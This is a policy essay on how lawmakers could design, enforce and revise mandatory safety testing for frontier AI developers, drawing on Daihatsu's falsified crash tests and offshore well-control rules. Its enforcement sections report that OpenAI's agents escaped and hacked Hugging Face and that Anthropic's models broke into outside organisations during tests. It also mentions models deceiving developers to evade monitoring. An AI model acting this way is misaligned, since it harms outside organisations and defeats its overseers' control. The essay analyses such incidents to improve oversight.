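California lawmakers have considered other arrangements. In its spring 2025 text, SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers that chose certification would gain some protection in injury lawsuits. This would encourage developers to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 text, would require AI auditors to join a public state register before doing any audit that state law requires, and would let people report misconduct. The register would help the public identify auditors without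 changing who hires them.

### Take the choice away from the developer

Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act closer to the system that worked in Gujarat by charging developers a fee to pay for assessments and having the department assign a licensed verifier to each developer. The bill already charges developers a separate fee to fund a register of large companies.

The cost would be small for companies of this size. Suppose five developers each need two assessments a year at $3 million each, and repeating part of each assessment adds 10 percent. The total is $33 million a year, or $6.6 million per developer. A company that only just met the bill's revenue threshold would pay about 0.4 percent of its average annual revenue.

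The verifier should stay with a developer long enough to understand its systems, perhaps two years, and then move on regardless of its findings. During that time and for a year afterwards, it should do no other paid work for that developer. A developer could object to a verifier because of a conflict of interest or a lack of expertise, and the department would have to publish its decision on the objection. The second team, which repeats part of the work, should come from another verifier or from the government's own testing centre. Doing some of this work would help the centre keep the skills it needs to judge verifiers' reports.

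A department that assigns evaluators may choose badly. A developer that hires its own can look for the best specialist in a narrow field, and both METR and Apollo had built up knowledge of the companies' systems before they moved in. The rule should therefore let developers hire anyone they like for additional tests. Those tests may well find more faults than the official ones, but developers should not be allowed to substitute them for the assigned assessment.

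## Enforce the requirement

A developer can leave a fault unrepaired even after an evaluator has found it and described it accurately. The law must therefore specify what happens after a missed or failed test and who can compel the developer to act.

### From a missed test to a court

Suppose specialist attackers must test a developer's biological weapons filter every three months. The next test is due on June 1, but the team is busy with a launch and skips it. A register of due dates, which the regulator can read, shows the missed test on June 2. The developer has 72 hours to report it and propose a new date. An inspector then checks the register and recent test records for other skipped tests.

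If the test is still outstanding, the regulator orders the developer to run it within 7 days. The attackers run it on June 12 and get through the filter. The developer must repair the filter and pass a new test. Until it does, the service may answer questions in the affected area of biology only for vetted users. If the developer ignores the order or the restriction, the regulator seeks a fine. The developer can challenge each step in court, but the restriction should stay in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The regulator can wait for the verdict before collecting the fine.

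Developers should be fined for skipping a test without permission, falsifying a record, hiding a failure or ignoring an order. A developer that reports a failed test on time and repairs the fault should not be fined.

US offshore inspectors can also escalate in steps, from issuing a warning to shutting down one component or the whole facility. The agency can add a fine for each day of a serious violation. A shutdown usually costs the operator more than the fine, because an idle deepwater rig costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a day and the fine runs to tens of thousands.

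All of this depends on the record. If the register shows a test that nobody ran, the inspector has no reason to come.

### How Daihatsu falsified its tests

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, admitted in April 2023 that it had falsified crash tests on four models, covering 88,000 vehicles built in Thailand and Malaysia. It had altered the door lining on the test cars but not on the cars it sold. An independent committee examined the company's other tests and in December reported irregularities in 174 more items across 25 test categories, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). In total, the scandal involved 64 models and 3 engines.

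Daihatsu's earliest case of misconduct dated from 1989, and cases became much more common after 2014. ARY News' *Daihatsu to halt all vehicle shipments* reports that the misconduct was discovered only because of a whistleblower. The government's approval system had therefore missed frequent falsification for about nine years.

The committee blamed "extreme pressure due to an excessively tight and rigid development schedule" (summary quoted in Manila Bulletin, *Toyota subsidiary to halt shipment of all models over rigged safety tests*, 2023). Crash tests came late in development, when the sales date was already fixed, so staff felt they had to pass on the first attempt. The committee also found that managers lacked expertise and that nobody would have detected cheating. Its chair, Makoto Kaiami, said staff could not report problems up the chain of command (CarSifu, *Toyota vows reform after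 affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*).

Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. In January 2024, Japan's transport ministry ordered the company to reform and revoked its approval of three small trucks. The ministry also checked the other models still in production and let shipments resume in stages as it confirmed that each model met the standards. Toyota and Daihatsu said they knew of no accidents linked to the false results. Many of the cars would apparently have passed an honest test, so cheating mostly saved the staff time.

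### Records that are hard to falsify

The committee sorted the 174 items into three kinds of cheating, and each calls for a different safeguard. In 143, staff had written something false in a test report. In 28, they had tampered with the vehicle or the test equipment, for example by setting off an airbag with a timer instead of the car's own sensor. They had fabricated or altered the underlying data in only 3.

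An inspector with the raw data can detect a false report by recalculating the result. For an AI filter, the raw data includes every request, every answer, the verdict on each one and the exact version of the system. A summary such as "3,000 requests, no failures" is much easier to invent than these records. California's SB 53 has no general requirement to keep such data. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years, but this covers only what the document originally contained.

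Time stamps make it harder to alter the data later if someone outside the company holds a copy. Each evening, a developer could calculate a hash of the day's test records and send it to the regulator. The hash reveals nothing about the tests. But if the developer edits June's records in August, they will no longer match the hashes it sent in June. This doesn't help if the records were false from the start.

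A witness can catch tampering with the system under test if they know what to look for. A witness who watched Daihatsu's airbag inflate would have seen the car pass. To catch the tampering, they would have had to inspect the wiring first or pick the car from the production line. The AI equivalent is to let the witness choose the test requests on the day of the test and send them to the live service through an ordinary account.

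Unannounced repeats catch all three kinds, and a modest number is enough. Suppose 5 of a developer's 100 test records are false and repeating a test always reveals a false record. An inspector who repeats 10 randomly chosen tests has about a 42 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and one who repeats 30 has about an 84 percent chance. Repeating a crash test destroys another car, but repeating an AI test takes some computing time and a saved copy of the tested version. The mandate should therefore require developers to keep that version until an inspector can no longer ask for a repeat.

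### What random inspections achieved

Measuring whether inspections make workplaces safer is hard because agencies often inspect after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit are already more dangerous than average. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by inspecting some randomly chosen workplaces in hazardous industries.

In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. The inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a congressional committee. The researchers detected no effect on jobs, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

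Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the design of a later trial, which covered federal inspections of the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, many with injury rates two to four times the US average. The same three researchers estimated that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 percent. They also calculated that the agency could have prevented more than twice as many injuries if it had used a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect.

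These are good reasons to fund inspectors, but the studies can't separate the effect of the visits from the effect of the orders and fines that followed. They also measured frequent injuries. Nobody can count the biological attacks that an inspection of an AI company prevented, so a regulator would have to judge its inspections by late tests, false records and the time developers take to repair faults.

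Choosing which companies to inspect matters less for frontier AI. Brookings estimated that SB 53's fuller duties cover only five to eight companies, so a regulator can visit them all. The regulator should choose at random when to arrive and which tests to repeat.

### When skipping a test pays

Let S be what a developer gains by skipping a test, p the chance that someone finds out, and F the fine. Let L be the other losses that the developer itself expects from skipping, such as compensation after an accident that the test would have prevented. Skipping pays when

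S > pF + L

Suppose a test delays a release by 14 days and the model would earn $5 million a day in profit. Skipping the test gains $70 million, assuming customers don't just buy two weeks later. The table shows how likely detection must be to remove that gain, leaving out L for now.

| Penalty if caught | Cost to the developer | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $1 million | Cannot deter, even at 100% |
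| Fine of 3% on turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 4.7% |
| $1 million fine and 30 days off the market | $151 million | 46% |
| $1 million fine and 90 days off the market | $451 million | 16% |
| 3% fine and 30 days off the market | $1.65 billion | 4.2% |

Even if detection were certain, a regulator would have to impose a $1 million fine for 70 separate violations to match the gain. The 3 percent fine would be large enough if imposed in full, but regulators rarely impose the maximum. If they imposed a tenth of it, or $150 million, the chance of detection would have to be 47 percent for the expected fine to match the gain.

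Regulators can set the length of a market ban without knowing how much the developer earns per day. If a developer gains 14 days by breaking the rule and has a 10 percent chance of being caught, a 140-day ban makes it break even on average, whether it earns $5 million or $50 million a day. But a ban also hurts customers, so it should normally cover only the new release and leave the older, tested service running.

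Liability and reputation add to the deterrent. Suppose skipping the test raises the chance of a serious accident by 1 in 1,000, and such an accident would cost the developer $20 billion. L is then $20 million. If customers who learned about the skipped test would take away $200 million of business, the $1 million fine would deter once the detection rate reached 25 percent, and the 3 percent fine once it reached about 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and a drafter should not count on them. Customers, for example, can react only if someone publishes the violation.

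The formula also assumes that someone at the company does the calculation. Daihatsu's testers were worried about a deadline, and the managers who set it may not have known what it led to. A fine on the company affects those testers only indirectly. The rule could require a named senior manager to sign each test report and a statement that the schedule left enough time to run the test and repeat it. That would give at least one person with power over the launch date a personal reason to ask whether the testers had enough time.

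### Enforcement powers in AI law

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Information | Can demand documents | Incident reports and risk summaries; general subpoena power | Incident reports and company disclosures | Incident reports and risk summaries; yearly outside audits from 2028 |
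| Power to test the model | Yes, itself or through experts | None in the law | None in the law | None for the state |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Court review | EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise a fine | State courts | State courts | State courts |
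| Whistleblowers | EU whistleblower directive | Own protections for certain staff | State's general whistleblower law | Own protections from 2027 |

By the calculation above, only the EU's maximum fine could deter a large developer by itself. A company that refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model faces the same maximum fine as one that fails the requirements. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond. Its power to fine developers of general-purpose models began only on August 2, 2026.

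New York lowered its maximum fines before the bill became law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Brookings. With a 10 percent chance of detection, even the larger fine would have offset only $3 million of the $70 million gain.

Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own safety framework, failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident or making a false statement about its risks or compliance. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026), sets no fine for smaller frontier developers, although they must also report serious incidents.

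SB 53 sets no period for a developer to correct a breach before the state may sue, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act allows 30 days for technical defects. The EU Act has no fixed period either, but the Commission can first hold talks with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the matter. The EU's approach seems better because the regulator can match the deadline to the danger.

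Whistleblowers strengthen enforcement, whatever the size of the fines, because they make violations more likely to be detected. SB 53 forbids developers to silence or punish a "covered employee" who takes certain concerns to the authorities, according to a California Legislature analysis. The term covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a faked test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but can win only court orders and legal fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). A testing mandate should protect everyone who works on the system, including contractors, and compensate them for lost pay.

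Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits, though the developer hires the auditor. The state's whistleblower rules start on January 1, 2027, a year before the duties on audits and safety frameworks (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* sets out the fines. Members of the public can't sue under the Illinois or New York laws, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so enforcement depends on one office in each state.

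The deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. Illinois allows 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), while California allows 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### California's case against OpenAI

The first large test of enforcement in the US came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. California's SB 53 was of little use. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

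The threshold in the text is high. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Theft of passwords or a breach of the company is not enough by itself. A testing mandate can avoid this gap by making missed or failed tests reportable, whether or not harm follows.

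California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI for information in late September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards.

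On November 16, California sued OpenAI for public nuisance and for violating the Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business conduct, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. His office also complained that OpenAI had not answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

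OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and said it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state still has to prove its allegations.

In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the other remedies matter more than the fines. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state seeks $2,500 per violation, along with monitoring and secure test environments. At that rate, it would take 28,000 violations to reach $70 million. The state also wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. Having to give up profits fully deters a company only if it is certain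 to be caught. An order to change practices could do more, because it could in effect create a testing duty for OpenAI, though not for other companies.

### Other allegations and open cases

A second dispute concerns SB 53 directly. In September, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. In the safety framework it published in May, OpenAI promised to rate each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control. But the company's reports on a preview of GPT-5.6, on GPT-5.6 itself and on GPT-6 Astra contained no such ratings, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

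OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its approach, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't cover loss of control. OpenAI may have made the ratings without publishing them, but the risk assessment summaries that SB 53 requires must include the results. On the reported facts, the allegation looks serious, though it is unproven. If a court upheld all three allegations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, which is less than 15 hours of revenue for a model earning $5 million a day.

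Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. By November, at least eight states had also sued OpenAI over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users, and since January, California has been investigating sexual images made with xAI's Grok. Those cases concern what the products did to people and don't involve a testing law.

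Anthropic's models also broke into outside organisations during tests. Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but that remark was not a formal step, and the November suit names only OpenAI. No one has enforced the New York and Illinois laws, because neither takes effect until January 1, 2027.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation. The monitoring would look for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, so the duty would apply to an incident like the one at Hugging Face. To enforce it, the state would still need a way to check that the monitors were switched on, and a penalty larger than the cost of running them.

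## Review and revise the requirement

Within a year of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI asked California to amend it. The company had an interest in the new wording, but the Hugging Face attack had also exposed a real gap. Anyone who revises a testing rule will get similar requests that reflect a real lesson and also serve the company's interests.

Testing rules become outdated when equipment changes so much that the prescribed test no longer fits it. Records may also show that a test almost never finds a fault, or an accident may show that it misses an important one. The companies that pay for the tests keep pressing for looser requirements, and they follow the details more closely than the public does.

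### Ten years of well control rules

BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, issued its rule on blowout preventers and well control in April 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The rule drew on recommendations from several investigations and gathered BSEE's scattered requirements into one part of the regulations.

President Trump ordered the Interior Department to reconsider the rule a day before its first anniversary. Three days later, according to Harvard EELP's timeline, BSEE got 21 days to recommend whether to suspend, revise or rescind it. BSEE claims in *Regulatory Reform* that its career engineers used lessons from putting the rule into practice. The Interior Department's announcement of the final version, *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019), gave the removal of unnecessary burdens as the reason.

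That 2019 revision kept most of the 2016 rule but changed requirements for well design, cementing, monitoring and preventers, and added the optional 21-day test interval. In Offshore Engineer's *BSEE Revises Well Control Rule*, the American Petroleum Institute said the revision would better protect workers. Environmental groups sued, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence and expert findings behind the 2016 rule without explaining why.

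In January 2021, President Biden ordered a review of the 2019 revision. BSEE found that many of its provisions helped keep drilling safe, and in 2023 it reversed only part of the revision. The Interior Department (2023) cited operators' experience and data on incidents involving preventers. The new rule tightened the reporting of failures and required that an underwater robot be able to open and close each shear ram, but it kept the 21-day option. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the groups suing, expected the changes to resolve the lawsuit.

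Some objections to the 2023 rule came from people who wanted strict regulation. The offshore safety blogger Bud (2022) warned that the proposed text might weaken the performance standard for preventers. He also published a retired engineer's objection to the plan to remove an option for submitting failure data.

After President Trump returned to office in 2025, an Interior Department order named the 2023 rule as one to suspend, revise or rescind, according to BSEE's regulatory agenda (2025). The proposal that followed on February 23, 2026 was much milder than the order might suggest.

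| Requirement | 2019 rule | 2023 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start investigating a failure | Within 120 days | Within 90 days | Within 120 days |
| Send failure reports to | A third party, if BSEE has named one | That third party and BSEE | A third party, if BSEE has named one |
| Qualifications of the outside certifier | No duty to send them to BSEE | Sent with the permit application | Kept by the operator and shown on request |

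The notice in the Federal Register (2026) gives little evidence for these changes. BSEE cites its experience and its "routine interactions" with operators, but no failure statistics. BSEE expects the changes to save the whole industry $43,441 a year.

BSEE also argues that the extra 30 days could spare operators from bringing a preventer to the surface too early, which interrupts the work. That would be a good reason, but one idle day on a deepwater rig costs several times the estimated yearly saving, so BSEE either left this benefit out of its estimate or expects it to be very rare.

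Harvard EELP warns that rolling back the post-2010 rules increases the risk to offshore workers, though it does not estimate the effect of these three changes. The proposal had not taken effect by August 11, 2026, when the eCFR text still had the 90-day limit and required reports to BSEE.

### Tell learning from lobbying

Each revision since 2016 began with an order from a new president, so elections explain the timing better than any discovery about blowout preventers. That is a warning sign, but a politically timed review can still reach sound conclusions. An administration that thought the 2019 rule had weakened safety reviewed the 21-day option and kept it, which is some reason to think the option was more than a favour to industry.

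The time limit for starting an investigation looks worse. It went from 120 days to 90, and BSEE now proposes returning to 120. Neither the 2023 announcement nor the 2026 notice gives figures on whether investigations that start later find less.

It helps to ask what evidence would have led the agency to the opposite decision. An agency that can't name any probably made its decision before the review. If BSEE had said in advance that it would keep the 90-day limit unless, say, a tenth of investigations forced an early retrieval, outsiders could have checked the count.

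It also matters whether a change removes evidence that the next reviewer will need. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics, the third party that collects BSEE's failure reports, keeps individual reports confidential and publishes totals. Confidentiality encourages companies to be candid. BSEE expects to keep access to failure "results and trends", but an inspector can't identify the rig with the bad valve from a trend. If operators are filing the same report twice, a shared form would fix that without ending BSEE's access to individual reports.

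The reviewer's other duties can create a bias too. Until 2011, one agency both leased the seabed to oil companies and policed their safety. Schuler (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, recounts that the government split the agency after the disaster because those roles were widely seen as conflicting. In July 2026 the Interior Department recombined them, while a new law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf. Officials say that protections will not change. Even so, an agency under orders to expand drilling is poorly placed to decide alone whether a test is worth the delay. A separate body should review the evidence, or at least publish its own opinion of the agency's conclusion.

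### Dates, incidents and expiry

A fixed review date requires the regulator to re-examine the rule even when nobody is complaining. Reviews take staff time, and lobbyists can plan for the date. The date can also fall at a bad time, such as a few months before an important study finishes. The law should therefore let the regulator reschedule a review but not postpone it indefinitely.

Reviews after incidents have better evidence and more public support, but they tend to concentrate on the last accident. They can also be slow; the 2016 rule came six years after the blowout. A regulator that waits for disasters will learn nothing from the faults that nearly caused one, so near misses should also trigger a review. The regulator should have the power to issue temporary orders while the review is under way.

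An expiry clause goes further, because the rule lapses unless somebody renews it. This stops regulators from keeping a useless test out of habit, but it also lets opponents end a useful one by doing nothing. In July 2023, Congress failed to renew the programme for securing high-risk chemical plants, and federal inspectors lost their authority to inspect them. Expiry is safer for waivers and relaxed testing intervals, since the stricter rule returns if nobody acts. Companies will object that this leaves them with outdated burdens, which is a reason to combine expiry with fixed review dates.

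A regulator can pilot a change to see what it does before applying it to everyone. It should assign companies at random to the old or the new rule, because those that volunteer for a longer test interval may have the best-maintained equipment. It should also decide in advance which results would end the pilot.

The main difficulty is collecting enough test results to detect a difference. Suppose 4 percent of pressure tests on blowout preventers fail after two weeks and 6 percent after three, as would happen if faults built up steadily. With 20 rigs on each schedule, a trial would have to run for four to five years to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It could not measure any change in the rate of blowouts. AI regulators could run some pilots much faster, for example by having every developer use an old and a new filter test side by side for six months.

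### Put technical detail in separate standards

A regulator can keep the main duties in its rule and leave the procedures to a technical standard. The NRC does this for nuclear plants by adopting named editions of the ASME codes, and it can attach conditions or leave parts out. BSEE had 125 industry standards in its offshore rules before June 2026, when it added 23 and updated 40 others.

Naming a specific edition of a standard in a regulation keeps control with the government but delays updates. A 1999 method for measuring water and sediment in crude oil stayed in the rules until August 2026, when BSEE replaced it with the 2020 edition. BSEE expected no extra cost from the June changes because the industry already used the newer standards. A similar delay could matter more for a standard on testing blowout preventers.

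Adopting every new edition automatically would end the delay, but it would let a private body change the law. The American Petroleum Institute publishes Standard 53, which has a 21-day test interval, and also lobbied BSEE to accept that interval. Without the clause that gives the federal rule precedence, adopting the standard could have brought in the longer interval with little public debate.

Standards bodies may also charge for their documents or let people read them only on screen. The groups that sued in 2019 complained that BSEE had adopted one industry bulletin without giving the public a proper chance to comment.

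A compromise is to divide the material by how much judgement it involves. The public rule should contain the safety function, the pass criterion and the longest test interval. A standard can describe the equipment and the test steps, and new editions of those parts could take effect after 180 days unless the regulator objects. Everyone the standard binds or protects should be able to read it for free.

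This division would suit frontier AI, where test methods change faster than laws. But developers employ many of the people who understand the tests and would probably dominate a standards committee. The regulator should pay for independent experts to attend, and it should publish how each member voted.

### Collect the data before the review

A regulator that starts collecting data only when the review begins will depend on whatever data the companies kept. The mandate should require the following from the start.

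| Data | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by tests | How often hidden faults arise | A test that finds none may be unable to find any |
| Failures found in use | What the tests missed | Some faults stay hidden because no demand has occurred |
| Near misses | Which safeguards came close to failing | Companies report fewer if they expect punishment |
| Cost of each test | Whether a cheaper method would do | The company asking for relief supplies the figures |
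| Harm caused by tests | Whether a test creates more faults than it finds | Staff may record the harm as an ordinary breakdown |

Companies also need to report how many tests they ran and how long the equipment was in service, because five failures in 50 tests is a much higher failure rate than five in 5,000.

The definition of a failure should not depend on whether it caused harm. The blowout preventer rule in the eCFR defines a failure as "any condition that prevents the equipment from meeting the functional specification". If a failure leads the manufacturer to change a design or the operator to change a procedure, the rule also requires the operator to report the change within 30 days. These reports show a reviewer what companies have already learned.

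Data on people can also inform a review. eCFR's *Well Operations and Equipment* requires crews to hold a weekly well-control drill and record how long it took. A reviewer could use those times to check whether the drills still improve the crews' performance.

Comparing failures found by tests with failures found in use gives a rough upper limit on test coverage. If tests found 30 faults in a year and 10 more appeared in use, the tests caught at most 75 percent of the faults, since others may still be hidden.

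Before dropping a test that has never found a fault, the regulator should have someone plant faults to check that the test works. In an AI system, for example, an engineer could switch off one filter in an isolated copy of the service without telling the testers. If the testers find all ten of ten planted faults, the test catches at least 74 percent of faults of that kind, at 95 percent confidence. The lack of real findings is then some evidence that such faults are rare, and longer intervals between tests may be reasonable. If the testers miss several, the regulator should replace the test instead of cancelling it.

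### Review provisions in AI law

SB 53's yearly review is narrow. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that decide which models and developers the law covers, but only the legislature can change them. Large developers must also review their own safety frameworks at least once a year. Neither review requires the state to check whether the developers' tests find faults.

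The state's Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary of the serious incidents reported to it, starting in 2027. The summary may omit incidents that fall below the reporting threshold, as the Hugging Face attack did, so a legislature that relied on it could miss the clearest evidence for changing the law.

In the EU, companies that sign the Code of Practice reassess their frameworks every year. Under the AI Act, the AI Office must encourage revision of the Code itself "as appropriate", particularly as new standards appear, but the Act sets no date. The European Commission can also change the computing threshold for models with systemic risk without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block the change. This arrangement suits a number that will go out of date, because elected bodies keep a veto without having to pass each update.

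*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, treats SB 53 as a first step that should produce evidence for later laws. Ziosi and the other contributors recommend that California strengthen its capacity for evaluating models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation on incidents is the most urgent, because later reviews depend on it.

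The report also discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the Office of Emergency Services. Because the field has so few experts, reviewers will often have worked for the companies or will later join them. Anyone who advises on a revision should have to make the same kind of disclosure.

### Do not name a benchmark in a statute

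A benchmark stops being useful once most models solve nearly all of its tasks. By the time of the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the 898 tasks in the company's hacking evaluation at least once. METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which suggests that other tests may also stop being useful sooner than drafters expect.

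Suppose a bill names a benchmark on which the best model scores 40 percent, and scores have been rising by 20 points a year. Models would reach 90 percent in two and a half years, or in about 16 months if scores rose 1.9 times as fast. New York's RAISE Act takes effect more than 18 months after the legislature passed its first version, so a benchmark named in a similar bill could be nearly useless by the time the law took effect. If the law required extra safeguards for models scoring above 50 percent, every leading model would need them, and the score would no longer help the regulator decide which model to examine first.

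The statute should instead name the ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and leave the choice of tests to the regulator. This gives officials discretion that companies will try to influence, since an easier safeguard test or a harder capability test could save them a great deal of money. A review clause can limit that risk:

1. The regulator reviews the list of tests every six months and the rest of the rule every two years. It starts an extra review within 30 days of a serious incident or near miss.
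2. Before each review, it publishes the question, the data it will use, and the results that would lead it to tighten, relax or keep the requirement.
3. A company that asks for a change must hand over all its relevant test records, including those that weaken its case.
4. Before replacing a test, the regulator runs the old and new versions on the same models and publishes how the verdicts differ. If a model that failed the old test passes the new one, it must explain why.
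5. The existing requirement stays in force if a review is late. Any relaxation ends after two years unless the regulator renews it on published evidence.

The fourth paragraph requires access to older models, so developers would have to keep copies of them for the regulator. If a new test covers an ability that no earlier test measured, there will be no old verdict to compare, and the regulator will have to justify its pass criterion with other evidence.
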